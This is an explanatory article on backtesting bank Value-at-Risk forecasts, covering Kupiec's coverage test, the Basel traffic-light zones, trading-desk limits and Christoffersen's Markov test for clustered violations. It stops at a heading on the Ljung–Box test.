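# Testing quantile forecasts: correct coverage, clustered violations and the dynamic quantile test

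## Quantile forecasts and what it means for them to be right

A quantile forecast is a value that an uncertain outcome should fall at or below with a stated probability. The best-known example is a bank's one-day 1% Value-at-Risk (VaR), the trading result that the bank expects to match or do worse than on only one day in a hundred. Banks adopted the measure widely in the 1990s (Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2009, *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*). Under a 1996 amendment to the Basel Accord, the international agreement on bank capital, supervisors then let banks base part of their required capital on VaR forecasts from the banks' own models. A bank that understates its VaR can therefore hold less capital, so supervisors and risk managers compare the forecasts with actual results, a practice called backtesting.

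Quantile forecasts are hard to check because nobody ever observes a quantile. A forecast of 20 degrees for noon tomorrow can be compared with a thermometer reading. But if a bank forecasts a 1% VaR of 10 million dollars and then loses 3 million, it learns almost nothing about whether the forecast was right. A loss of 12 million would not refute the forecast either, since the forecast allows for larger losses 1% of the time. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (Davis, 2014) adds that each day's outcome comes from a different distribution, because the information behind the forecast changes overnight, and the market supplies only one draw from each. No one can check the forecast for a particular day, but one can work out how a long run of forecasts and outcomes should look if the forecasts were right, and then check whether the actual run looks that way.

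### Quantiles and violations

The $p$-quantile of a random quantity $Y$ is the smallest value $v$ for which $P(Y \le v) \ge p$. If $Y$ has a continuous distribution, so that no single value has positive probability, then $P(Y \le v) = p$ for this $v$. For example, the 1% quantile of the standard normal distribution is about −2.33.

A forecaster needs the conditional quantile. Let $y_t$ be the profit or loss on day $t$, and let $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ be everything known at the close of the day before, including past results, past forecasts, the bank's positions and the state of the market. The conditional $p$-quantile for day $t$ is the smallest $v$ for which $P(y_t \le v \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}) \ge p$. It changes with the information. If tomorrow's profit is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 4.3 million dollars, its 1% quantile is −10 million. If news this evening doubles the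 standard deviation, the quantile drops to −20 million, even if the distribution of profits over many years is unchanged.

The quantile forecast $q_t$ is the forecaster's estimate of this number, and $p$ is its coverage level. Sign conventions differ, but the choice makes no substantive difference. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, quotes VaR as a positive loss, as banks do, so a VaR of 10 million dollars corresponds to $q_t = -10$ million. Davis and others count losses as positive and refer to a 99% quantile in the upper tail.

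A violation is a day on which the outcome falls at or below the forecast. The violation indicator $I_t$ is 1 on those days and 0 on all others. The following five days come from an invented record, with amounts in millions of dollars and $p$ at 1%.

| Day | Forecast $q_t$ | Outcome $y_t$ | $I_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.0 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −10.2 | −4.7 | 0 |
| 3 | −10.1 | −12.6 | 1 |
| 4 | −13.5 | −11.0 | 0 |
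| 5 | −13.0 | 6.3 | 0 |

The violation sequence is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The loss on day 4 would have been a violation on any of the first three days, but by day 4 the forecast had moved far enough that it was not. The sequence discards the size of each loss, so a loss of 60 million on day 3 would also have given a 1. But it makes the days comparable. The outcomes may come from very different distributions, but if the forecasts are right, each indicator equals 1 with the same probability $p$.

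### The null hypothesis and its consequences

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that it tries to refute. Here the claim is that the forecasts are right, meaning that

$$E[I_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] = p \quad \text{for every day } t.$$

Since $I_t$ is either 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability of a violation. The condition therefore requires that nobody with the information in $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ could, on any day, have given a more accurate probability of a violation than the forecaster did. *Evaluating Interval Forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) made this kind of conditional evaluation central to the subject. Earlier work had mostly tested whether forecasts were right on average.

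Two facts follow from the condition, and nearly every test uses one or the other.

The violations are independent Bernoulli($p$) draws. A Bernoulli($p$) variable equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, like a toss of a biased coin. To prove the claim, take any string of zeros and ones $i_1, \dots, i_T$ and ask how probable it is. The information $\mathcal{F}_{T-1}$ includes all outcomes and forecasts up to day $T-1$, and so all violations up to that day. Whatever they were, the null hypothesis puts the probability of a violation on day $T$ at $p$. Hence

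$$P(I_1 = i_1, \dots, I_T = i_T) = P(I_1 = i_1, \dots, I_{T-1} = i_{T-1}) \cdot p^{i_T}(1-p)^{1-i_T}.$$

Repeating this step for each day from $T-1$ back to day 1 leaves the product of $p^{i_t}(1-p)^{1-i_t}$ over all $T$ days, which is the probability of the string under $T$ independent tosses of the same coin.

The proof does not assume normality, stable volatility or any particular model behind the forecasts. Davis proves a more general result by the same induction, assuming only that the conditional distributions are continuous, so that a value with probability exactly $p$ below it exists. Nolde and Ziegel (2016), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, call it remarkable that the number of violations $x$ then has a binomial distribution under essentially no assumptions about the data. The distribution has mean $Tp$ and variance $Tp(1-p)$. The proof does require one-day-ahead forecasts. Forecasts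 of ten-day profit made on consecutive days share nine days of outcomes, so their violations tend to occur together.

The other consequence concerns the deviations $I_t - p$, which form a martingale difference sequence. The phrase describes a sequence whose next value always has expectation zero, given everything known so far; the winnings from successive rounds of a fair game are the standard case. Subtracting $p$ from both sides of the null hypothesis gives $E[I_t - p \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}] = 0$, which is the definition. Now let $Z_{t-1}$ be any quantity known the day before (with finite mean). Then

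$$E[(I_t - p)\,Z_{t-1}] = E\big[Z_{t-1}\,E[I_t - p \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}]\big] = 0,$$

so nothing known beforehand correlates with the violations. Berkowitz and colleagues organise the existing tests around this equation. $Z_{t-1}$ may be yesterday's violation, the forecast itself or yesterday's return, and each choice yields a test. The dynamic quantile test puts several of them into one regression.

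### Coverage on average, independence and conditional coverage

The null hypothesis is a strong claim, and much of the literature tests weaker ones that differ in how much information the forecast must take into account.

Unconditional coverage requires only that violations occur with probability $p$ on average over time, $E[I_t] = p$. It does not take into account what the forecaster knew. Paul Kupiec's 1995 test checks unconditional coverage by counting violations.

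Independence holds when the past record of days with and without violations does not help predict the next violation. It does not restrict how often violations occur. Campbell gives the example of a bank that reports its 10% VaR when the rules ask for the 1% VaR. Its violations may be unpredictable, but they will come ten times too often. He also describes the opposite failure, in which 1% VaR violations always arrive in pairs. After the first violation of a pair, the chance of another the next day is 100%, whatever the average rate.

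Conditional coverage, the null hypothesis, means that the probability of a violation is $p$ on every day, given all of $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$. It implies unconditional coverage, by averaging over days, and independence of the violations, by the Bernoulli result.

Many papers use "conditional coverage" to mean a correct violation rate combined with independent violations, because Christoffersen's well-known test of that name uses only past violations. In *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*, Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) avoid this ambiguity by defining calibration relative to a chosen information set, which may be smaller than the full one, and they classify the standard tests by the set each uses. Kupiec's test conditions on nothing, and Christoffersen's conditions on whether there was a violation the previous day. The dynamic quantile test conditions on several past violations and,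 in some versions, on the forecast as well.

### Why independent violations at the right rate are not enough

The converse of the Bernoulli result is false, because violations can be independent and occur at the right rate even when the VaR forecasts are wrong. Campbell nevertheless writes that a series of VaR figures is accurate if its violations have these two properties. Christoffersen's insight, as Diebold (2018) recalls in *Peter Christoffersen and Forecast Evaluation*, was that the zeros and ones must have the right mean and also be independent and identically distributed. This condition is necessary, but it is easily misread as sufficient. A small example shows why it is not.

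Suppose a trading desk's daily profit is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation, or volatility, of either 1 million or 2 million dollars. A separate fair coin toss sets each day's volatility, and everyone learns the result the evening before. The correct 1% quantile forecast is then −2.33 million for a low-volatility day and −4.65 million for a high-volatility day. A forecaster who ignores the coin issues the long-run 1% quantile every day. This is −4.11 million, the value at which the probabilities of a lower profit under the two normal distributions average to 1%.

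On a calm day the profit falls that low with probability 0.00002 and on a rough day with probability 0.01998. The average is 0.01, so unconditional coverage holds exactly. The violations are also independent, because each depends only on that day's coin and profit, which are unrelated to those of other days. The lazy forecaster's violations are therefore independent Bernoulli(0.01) draws, just like the correct forecaster's, and no test that uses only the zeros and ones can tell them apart, however long the record. But anyone who has seen the coin can predict violations, because they are nearly impossible on half the days and about twice as likely as the stated 1% on the other half, so $E[I_t \mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}]$ never equals 1%.

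The lazy forecaster has done nothing wrong if the coin was out of sight, because −4.11 million is the conditional quantile given past profits alone. Holzmann and Eulert (2014), in *The role of the information set for forecasting*, prove that ideal forecasts give independent Bernoulli violations for any information set that contains at least the past outcomes. Independent violations therefore do not show how much the forecaster knew. They also prove a converse under a stronger condition. If the conditional distributions are continuous and strictly increasing, $q_t$ is the conditional quantile exactly when $I_t$ has probability $p$ and is independent of the whole of $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$. Because $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ is enormous, a tester has to pick a few variables from it. In the example, any test that included the known volatility would, with enough data, expose the lazy forecaster.

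The example is artificial in one respect, because in real markets volatile days tend to follow volatile days. A forecaster who ignores volatility in a real market will therefore usually produce clustered violations, which a test of independence can detect. The coin in the example removes the clusters, but the forecasts are still wrong.

Forecasts worse than the lazy one also pass. In the present notation, Davis's "nonsense" forecaster uses a random device to choose each day's $q_t$. With probability 1%, it picks a forecast so high that the profit is bound to fall below it, and otherwise one so low that the profit never will. The violations are independent and occur at a rate of 1%, although the forecasts have nothing to do with the desk. Anyone who sees the forecast knows whether a violation will follow, which is a good reason for a test to include $q_t$ among the variables that should not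 predict violations.

### Two records with five violations

Two hypothetical banks each have a record of $T = 250$ daily forecasts, about one trading year, at coverage level $p = 1\%$. Each record has five violations, while the expected number under a correct model is 2.5. In record A, no two violations fall on neighbouring days, and none falls on the first or last day. In record B, they fall on days 101, 102, 103, 180 and 181.

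Counting violations cannot distinguish the two records. The null hypothesis also gives them the same probability, $0.01^5 \times 0.99^{245}$, because the order of independent tosses does not affect their joint probability. B may still look worse because records like it are rare under the null. Of all the ways to place five violations in 250 days, 92% leave no two side by side, and only about one in 65,000 groups them into at most two unbroken runs, as in B. A model that reacts slowly to a rise in volatility readily produces such runs, so the case against B rests on a comparison with what a faulty model would do.

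The likelihood ratio makes that comparison precise. The likelihood of a record under a model is the probability that the model assigns to it. Let $L_0$ be the likelihood under the null hypothesis and $L_1$ the highest likelihood that any member of some wider family of models attains. The statistic is

$$LR = 2(\log L_1 - \log L_0).$$

It cannot be negative, since the wider family includes the null model, and it grows as the null model fits worse relative to the best-fitting model in the family. The choice of family determines which failures the test can detect. A and B receive the same value if the family only lets the violation rate differ from 1%, but different values if it also lets the rate depend on whether there was a violation the day before.

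When the null hypothesis is true and the record is long, $LR$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables. The number of terms in the sum, called the degrees of freedom, is the number of parameters that the null hypothesis fixes and the wider family leaves free. $LR$ then exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time with one degree of freedom and 5.99 about 5% of the time with two, so these values are the cutoffs for rejecting the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

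The p-value is the probability under the null hypothesis of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, and is unrelated to the coverage level $p$. For a simple count of violations, the binomial distribution gives the p-value without approximation. The probability of five or more violations in 250 days is 10.8%, so a tester who rejects models only when the p-value is below 5% would not reject either bank's model based on the count.

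A test's size is how often it rejects a correct model. A test with a 5% threshold is meant to have a size of 5%, but its actual size can differ when the record contains only a few violations, because the chi-squared approximation can then be inaccurate. A test's power is how often it rejects an incorrect model, which depends on how the model is wrong. For example, a test that uses only the zeros and ones rejects the lazy forecaster above no more often than it would reject a correct model. Supervisors speak of a model "passing" a backtest, but, as Nolde and Ziegel point out, a failure to reject would be evidence of correctness only if the test had known power against every way a model can be wrong, and there are far too many ways for that.

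## Unconditional coverage: testing the number of violations

The most common check on a VaR model is to count its violations. A correct 1% VaR should produce about 2.5 violations over 250 trading days, and the tester has to decide how far the count can be from 2.5 before a faulty model is a better explanation than chance. Kupiec's likelihood ratio test provides a rule for this decision. In *Testing the test*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Karimalis, Alexander and Cerezetti call it the most widely used backtest and warn that its errors can be substantial. These errors can be calculated without simulation because the count has an exact binomial distribution under the null hypothesis.

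### Kupiec's likelihood ratio

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, let the violation rate be any constant $\pi$ between 0 and 1 and tested whether $\pi = p$. A day with a violation contributes a factor $\pi$ to the likelihood and a day without one contributes $1-\pi$, so a record with $x$ violations in $T$ days has likelihood

$$L(\pi) = \pi^{x}(1-\pi)^{T-x}.$$

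A test of unconditional coverage at one level needs only the number of violations, $x$, and not their dates. Gordy and McNeil (2018), in *Spectral backtests of forecast distributions with application to risk management*, call $x$ a sufficient statistic, meaning that the rest of the violation sequence adds no information for this purpose.

The logarithm of the likelihood has slope $x/\pi - (T-x)/(1-\pi)$, which is zero when $\pi$ equals the observed rate $x/T$. The best-fitting member of the family therefore has that rate, and the likelihood ratio statistic becomes

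$$LR_{uc} = 2\left[x\log\frac{x}{Tp} + (T-x)\log\frac{T-x}{T(1-p)}\right].$$

Each logarithm contains the ratio of an observed count to its expected value. When $x = 0$, the first term is zero. For $T = 250$ and $p = 1\%$, the expected counts are 2.5 days with a violation and 247.5 without. If a bank has five violations, the statistic is $2(5\log 2 + 245\log(245/247.5)) = 2(3.466 - 2.487) = 1.96$, which is below the 5% cutoff of 3.84 for one free parameter.

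| Violations $x$ | $LR_{uc}$ | Probability of exactly $x$ | Probability of $x$ or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.03 | 8.1% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.18 | 20.5% | 91.9% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 25.7% | 71.4% |
| 3 | 0.09 | 21.5% | 45.7% |
| 4 | 0.77 | 13.4% | 24.2% |
| 5 | 1.96 | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| 6 | 3.56 | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| 7 | 5.50 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.73 | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The probabilities assume a correct model. At the 5% level, the test accepts a year with one to six violations and rejects a year with none or with seven or more.

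### The true size in a one-year record

The last two columns give the test's true size. At the nominal 5% level, the test rejects a correct model 9.5% of the time, because such a model produces no violations in 8.1% of years and seven or more in 1.4%. At the nominal 10% level, the cutoff is 2.71, the test rejects zero or at least six violations, and the true size is 12.2%. At the nominal 1% level, the cutoff is 6.63, the test rejects only eight or more violations, and the true size is 0.4%. The chi-squared approximation therefore makes the test reject a correct model too often at the 5% and 10% levels and too rarely at the 1% level. The count has only a few plausible values, so moving the cutoff past one of them can change the size by several percentage points.

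Most of the excess rejections at the 5% level come from years without violations. Such a year gives a statistic of 5.03. The chi-squared distribution puts the probability of a value at least that large at 2.5%, but the true probability is 9.5%. For a record of $T$ days without violations, the statistic is $-2T\log(1-p)$, or about $0.0201T$ when $p$ is 1%, which exceeds the critical value of 3.84 once $T$ reaches 192. A correct 1% VaR has a 14.5% chance of having no violations in 192 days. Simulated p-values correct the distortion, as do p-values computed directly from the binomial distribution.

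### Power against a doubled violation rate

Suppose a bank's 1% VaR has a true violation rate of 2%. If its profits are normally distributed, its reported VaR is about 12% too small, because the 2% quantile lies 2.05 standard deviations below the mean and the 1% quantile lies 2.33 below. With 250 days of data, Kupiec's test rejects this model 24% of the time. The following figures come from the binomial distribution, with the test's cutoff at 3.84 throughout.

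| Days $T$ | Counts the test accepts | True size | Power against a 2% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 to 6 | 9.5% | 24% |
| 500 | 2 to 9 | 7.1% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 5 to 16 | 5.5% | 78% |

With four years of data, the test's size is close to its nominal value and its power is respectable. With one year, the test rejects the faulty model only two and a half times as often as a correct one. It does slightly better against a model that overstates risk. If the true violation rate is 0.5% instead of the stated 1%, the test rejects in 29% of years, nearly always because no violation occurred.

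If a tester waits four years, the bank will have changed its portfolio and probably its model. A tester can also get more information from a single year by counting violations at several coverage levels. Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016), in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, found that tests on four or more levels are much more powerful than a count at one level in detecting models that misstate the tail. These tests need more than the single VaR figure. Gordy and McNeil report that US banks have had to supply the extra information since 2013, when regulators began to collect the forecast probability of each day's result.

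Kupiec also proposed a test for very short records, based on the day $v$ of the first violation. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of $v-1$ days without a violation and then a violation is $p(1-p)^{v-1}$. The likelihood ratio compares this probability with its value at the best-fitting rate, $1/v$. For 1% forecasts, the 5% test rejects if the first violation occurs within six days or after more than 438. A model with a true rate of 2% has a violation in its first six days only 11% of the time, against 6% for a correct model, so the test has very little power. It also ignores all data after the first violation.

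### Exact and one-sided tests

The binomial test uses the exact distribution of the number of violations. The one-sided version, which tests only for too many violations, sums the probabilities of $x$ or more. In a 250-day record, the one-sided test at the 5% level rejects at six or more violations. Its true size is 4.1%, and its power against a 2% violation rate is 38%. Kupiec's two-sided test has a size of 9.5% and a power of 24%, so the one-sided test rejects fewer models with correct coverage and detects more models that understate risk.

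A one-sided test gains power to detect understated risk by giving up power to detect overstated risk. Most of the false rejections in Kupiec's test come from years with no violations, which rarely occur when a model understates risk. In *A New Set of Improved Value-at-Risk Backtests*, Ziggel, Berens and colleagues (2014) list the lack of one-sided critical values among the main drawbacks of the standard coverage tests, and their simulations also show significantly higher power for one-sided tests.

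A two-sided exact test needs a convention for computing the p-value, because the binomial distribution is asymmetric and "at least as extreme" has no single meaning. One convention doubles the smaller tail probability, which gives a p-value of 16% for no violations, 8% for six and 3% for seven. Another adds the probabilities of all counts no likelier than the observed one, which gives 19% for no violations and 4% for six. At the 5% level, neither convention leads to rejection for a year with no violations, but only the second does for six, so testers should state which one they used.

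Large-sample tests disagree among themselves as well. Kratz and colleagues describe two that stand beside the likelihood ratio. The score test divides the surplus of violations by its standard deviation under the null hypothesis,

$$Z = \frac{x - Tp}{\sqrt{Tp(1-p)}},$$

and compares the result with a standard normal distribution. The Wald test replaces $p$ in the denominator with the observed rate. For 250 days and a 1% VaR, a two-sided 5% score test starts to reject at six violations, the likelihood ratio test at seven and the Wald test at eight. All three agree in very long records. In a one-year record, a bank with seven violations passes or fails according to which formula its software contains, and the binomial distribution is easy enough to compute that there is little reason to use any of them.

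### When too few violations count as failure

A one-sided test suits a supervisor who wants banks to hold enough capital, because a bank whose model produces too few violations has overstated its risk and holds more capital than the rules demand. A two-sided test is better for users who need an accurate quantile. A trading desk whose limits depend on an inflated VaR takes less risk than its managers intended, and a forecaster who reports a 0.1% quantile as the 1% quantile has given the wrong number.

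Banks have recorded too few violations, often by a wide margin. Gordy and McNeil cite a study of Canadian banks from 1999 to 2005 that found two violations of 99% VaR in 7,354 daily observations, where a correct model would have produced about 74. Kupiec's statistic for that count is about 129. The observations come from several banks that trade in the same markets, so they are not independent, but no plausible dependence would explain so large a shortfall.

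One year without violations is much weaker evidence against the model. It has a probability of 8.1% when the model is correct, and the record has to reach 299 days before the chance of no violations falls below 5%. A low count may also have a cause outside the model. The Basel Committee points out in its *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* that fee income can hide a faulty risk model if the bank includes it in daily profit, because fees arrive steadily and VaR does not try to forecast them. A tester should find out what the bank counted as profit before blaming the model for too few violations.

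### The Basel traffic light

Bank supervisors also count violations, but they sort banks into three zones instead of using a single cutoff. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) introduced this scheme, which uses the number of violations of a bank's 99% VaR in the latest 250 trading days. Up to four violations put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone (now amber) and ten or more in the red. The Committee decided against a single cutoff because none keeps both false rejections and false acceptances rare. Rejecting models with five or more violations rejects 10.8% of correct models and accepts 12.8% of models with a true violation rate of 3%. Raising the cutoff to seven reduces false rejections to 1.4%, but the test then accepts 37.5% of the 3% models.

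The Committee's binomial table gives the chance that a bank lands in each zone.

| True violation rate | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

As a test, the traffic light is one-sided and checks only unconditional coverage. A bank with no violations is in the green zone, as is a bank with three. Ziggel and colleagues observe that the rule "reject if red" is a significance test with a level below 0.1%. The rule "reject if not green" has a size of 10.8%, more than the 5% that the Committee's definition might suggest. Amber begins at the first count for which the probability of that many violations *or fewer* reaches 95%. That count is five, since the probability of five or fewer violations is 95.9%. The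 size exceeds 5% because this 95.9% includes the probability of exactly five violations, which is already an amber result. The same rule applies to other record lengths, and with 500 days amber would begin at nine.

The zone affects how much capital the bank must hold. Under the 1996 rules, the bank multiplied its VaR-based requirement by 3 in the green zone, by 3.40 with five violations and by 4 in the red zone. In the current standard, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, these multipliers are 1.50, 1.70 and 2.00. Both versions raise the multiplier by 13% at five violations because five violations in 250 days suggest a rate of 2%, and for normal profits the 1% quantile lies 13% further from the mean than the 2% quantile. The increase therefore restores roughly the capital that a correct VaR would have required. The multiplier now applies to a requirement based mainly on expected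 shortfall, the average loss beyond a quantile, but it still depends on the number of VaR violations.

A result in the amber zone does not prove that a bank's model is flawed. The 1996 framework is explicitly not meant to punish bad luck, but a bank in this zone must show that its model is sound to avoid the higher multiplier. In the red zone, the increase is almost automatic.

The current rules also require the bank to count violations twice, once using the actual profit or loss and once using the hypothetical result that the previous evening's positions would have earned without further trading. The larger count decides the zone, and a day with a missing VaR or profit figure counts as a violation. These rules make a false alarm more likely than the published 10.8%. If each count separately had the correct binomial distribution, the chance that at least one reached five would be between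 10.8% and 21.6%, depending on how closely the two move together.

### Limits for single trading desks

The same standard adds a test for each trading desk that wants to use the bank's internal model. A desk loses that permission if, over the latest twelve months, it has more than 12 violations at the 99th percentile or more than 30 at the 97.5th. The bank must then calculate the desk's capital with the standardised approach, a set of formulas that the regulators prescribe. (Each desk must also pass a separate comparison of the profits in its risk model with those in its accounts, which is not a test of quantiles.)

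These desk-level limits are loose, so passing them rules out little beyond gross failure. A correct model would have more than 12 violations at the 99th percentile about twice in a million years. According to the Committee's table, a desk whose true violation rate is 5%, five times the stated rate, stays within that limit in 52% of years. The limit of 30 violations at the 97.5th percentile does not make up for this, since a desk would need a true violation rate of about 12% to exceed it in half of all years.

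The Committee's standards have no legal force until a country or the European Union adopts them. The desk limits belong to a revision of the market risk rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), which the Committee had scheduled for January 2023. According to a Basel Committee progress report, the revised standards were in force in nearly 40% of its 27 member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025. Desks in those jurisdictions do not necessarily face the limits. Wood (2026) reported in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* that Bank of Montreal and UBS are already under the new rules, but both opted for the standardised approach, so their desks have no internal model to lose.

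In late 2026, the trading book rules were not yet fully in force in the largest financial centres. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, gives the date for full implementation as 1 January 2027 in the European Union and January 2028 in the United Kingdom, which postponed these rules but is starting the rest of its Basel package a year earlier. The European date may not bring many desks under the limits, because the temporary relief Europe granted banks in June 2026 did little to encourage them to use internal models, according to Bautzer (2026) in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*. In early December, the European Commission had still not settled its final reforms, as Wilkes (2026) reported in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*.

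US regulators published proposals on 19 March 2026 (Forvis Mazars, *Basel III*), but the proposals set no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). Until the new rules take effect, banks with internal models in these places remain under the older regime, which relies on the bank-wide count of 99% violations.

### Equal counts from unequal records

Banks A and B get the same result from every test described so far, although B's violations came in two unbroken runs. For both banks, Kupiec's statistic is 1.96, with a chi-squared p-value of 16%, and both are in the amber zone with a multiplier of 1.70.

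Clustering can still affect the result of a count test, because the binomial distribution assumes independent violations. In Campbell's example, violations always come in pairs. If the pairs arrive at random, one every 200 days on average, the violation rate is exactly 1% and unconditional coverage holds. In a 250-day record, however, there is a 29% chance of no pairs and a 4% chance of four or more, and Kupiec's test rejects in both cases. It therefore rejects this model in about a third of all years, even though the model's unconditional coverage is correct. A rejection may mean that the rate is wrong or that the violations cluster, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

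Over a long record, a model can pass a coverage test by being too cautious in calm years and not cautious enough in volatile ones. Gordy and McNeil describe a study of five large US banks between 2001 and 2014 in which coverage tests rejected all five models as too conservative before and after the financial crisis, and as not conservative enough during it. In a single test of the whole period, these errors would have at least partly offset each other. Historical Simulation is prone to the same pattern because it takes its quantile from past results and adjusts slowly when volatility changes.

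Timing matters in one part of the 1996 framework, where it can work in the bank's favour. The Committee reasons that if markets shift abruptly, a sound model may produce many violations in a short time, all for the same reason. The supervisor might then require a quick update of the model instead of treating each violation as separate evidence. The Committee reserves this leniency for extraordinary circumstances. Bank B could make this argument for its three violations on days 101 to 103, but it would then have to explain the further violations on days 180 and 181.

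## Independence: testing for clusters in the record of violations

Bank B's violations fell in two unbroken runs, which show up only in the order of the zeros and ones in the violation sequence. Tests of independence use that order and need no other data. They differ in the kind of dependence they allow under the alternative hypothesis, which largely determines the clusters they can find.

### Why slow forecasts produce clusters

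Volatile days tend to follow volatile days, so a forecast that adapts slowly to a rise in volatility stays too high for days or weeks, and violations cluster. Historical Simulation adapts slowly because it weights every day in its window of past results equally. Pajhede (2015), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, cites a survey in which 73% of the banks that disclosed their VaR method used Historical Simulation.

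Suppose the Historical Simulation window holds 250 calm days with normally distributed profits, and volatility doubles overnight. The old 1% quantile now lies 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the chance of a violation rises from 1% to 12%. The forecast is roughly the third-lowest result in the window, so it moves little until several large losses have occurred at the higher volatility. When calm returns, those losses stay in the window for up to a year and hold the forecast too low, so violations almost stop. Large gains also signal higher volatility, but as Pajhede notes, Historical Simulation raises its risk estimate only after large losses.

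Campbell argues that a bank may find a string of unexpected losses harder to survive than a larger number spread evenly over time, because it is short of capital for the whole turbulent period. The Basel count does not depend on when violations occur, so four on consecutive days leave a bank in the green zone, while eight scattered across the year raise its multiplier.

### Christoffersen's Markov test

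To test for clusters, Christoffersen modeled the violation sequence as a first-order Markov chain, in which the probability of a violation depends only on whether there was one the day before. The chain's two parameters are $\pi_{01}$, the probability of a violation after a day without one, and $\pi_{11}$, the probability of a violation after a day with one.

The data enter through four counts. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of days with indicator $j$ that follow a day with indicator $i$. The first day has no predecessor, so the test takes it as given, and a 250-day record yields 249 transitions. The likelihood is

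$$L(\pi_{01},\pi_{11}) = (1-\pi_{01})^{n_{00}}\,\pi_{01}^{\,n_{01}}\,(1-\pi_{11})^{n_{10}}\,\pi_{11}^{\,n_{11}},$$

and the best-fitting parameters are the observed frequencies, $\hat\pi_{01} = n_{01}/(n_{00}+n_{01})$ and $\hat\pi_{11} = n_{11}/(n_{10}+n_{11})$.

| Record | $n_{00}$ | $n_{01}$ | $n_{10}$ | $n_{11}$ | $\hat\pi_{01}$ | $\hat\pi_{11}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 239 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.0% | 0% |
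| B | 242 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.8% | 60% |

Independence means that $\pi_{01} = \pi_{11}$. Under this restriction the best-fitting common rate is $\hat\pi = 5/249$ for both records, and the test statistic is

$$LR_{ind} = 2\left[\log L(\hat\pi_{01},\hat\pi_{11}) - \log L(\hat\pi,\hat\pi)\right],$$

with one degree of freedom. It comes to 0.20 for A and 19.05 for B, against a 5% cutoff of 3.84. The chi-squared distribution gives A a p-value of 65% and B a p-value of about one in 78,000. B's figure is close to the one in 65,000 that came from counting the ways to arrange five violations.

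The independence test places no restriction on the violation rate, so Christoffersen added a joint test, which imposes $\pi_{01} = \pi_{11} = p$, with two degrees of freedom and a 5% cutoff of 5.99. Its statistic splits exactly:

$$LR_{cc} = 2\left[\log L(\hat\pi_{01},\hat\pi_{11}) - \log L(p,p)\right] = LR_{uc} + LR_{ind}.$$

Adding and subtracting $\log L(\hat\pi,\hat\pi)$ inside the bracket splits the joint statistic into $LR_{ind}$ and Kupiec's statistic. Kupiec's statistic is calculated here without the first day, which changes it from 1.96 to 1.98 for both banks. The joint statistics are therefore 2.18 for A and 21.03 for B. Clustering accounts for 19.05 of B's 21.03, which explains why B is rejected.

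A joint test of coverage and independence can miss clustering that the independence test alone detects. In a year with four violations, two of them on neighbouring days, the independence statistic is 4.11, which leads to rejection. The coverage part adds only 0.78, so the joint statistic is 4.89, below its higher cutoff. Campbell gives a similar case, a 5% VaR with the right average rate of violations but a 20% chance of a violation after a violation. With one year of data, the independence test detects this fault 56% of the time and the joint test 50%. The independence test is the better choice for a tester who already suspects slow adaptation.

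For a 1% VaR and one year of data, the independence test is close to a search for neighbouring violations. If the record has two, three or four violations, one neighbouring pair is enough to reject the model at the 5% level. With five violations, a single pair gives a test statistic of 3.15 and the model passes. The test rejects a correct model in only about 1.4% of years, far below the nominal 5%, because such a model rarely produces neighbouring violations.

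### Violations that recur without touching

The Markov test checks for dependence only between consecutive days, but the violations in a cluster are often further apart. In the example of doubled volatility, the chance of a violation is 12% a day until the forecast adapts, so violations occur about eight days apart on average. This is a severe failure of a 1% VaR, yet most of the violations would have no other violation on the day before or after.

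Record C moves B's violations slightly apart, to days 101, 103, 105, 180 and 182. They are still clustered, but no two fall on consecutive days, so C has the same four transition counts as A and the same statistic of 0.20. Campbell points out that an independence test finds only the anomalies its alternative hypothesis describes. If the chance of a violation depends on what happened a week ago and not on yesterday, the Markov test cannot detect this dependence.

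A Markov chain with a longer memory could remedy this, but remembering $k$ days takes $2^k$ parameters, which is 32 for one trading week and over a million for a month. Pajhede reduces them to two: the probability of a violation when at least one occurred in the previous $k$ days, and the probability when none did. The formulas of the Markov test then carry over, with "a violation yesterday" replaced by "a violation in the last $k$ days". For C with $k = 5$, 16 of the 245 usable days have a violation in the previous five days. Violations occur on three of these days, a rate of 19%, against 0.9% on the other days. The independence statistic is 10.43.

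The tester has to choose $k$. Pajhede says there is no clear choice, though he suggests 5, 10 or 20 days. A small $k$ misses slower patterns, while a large one dilutes sharp clusters by grouping the day after a violation with many quieter days. B's statistic falls from 19.05 to 11.77 when $k$ goes from one to five.

### The Ljung–Box test on several lags

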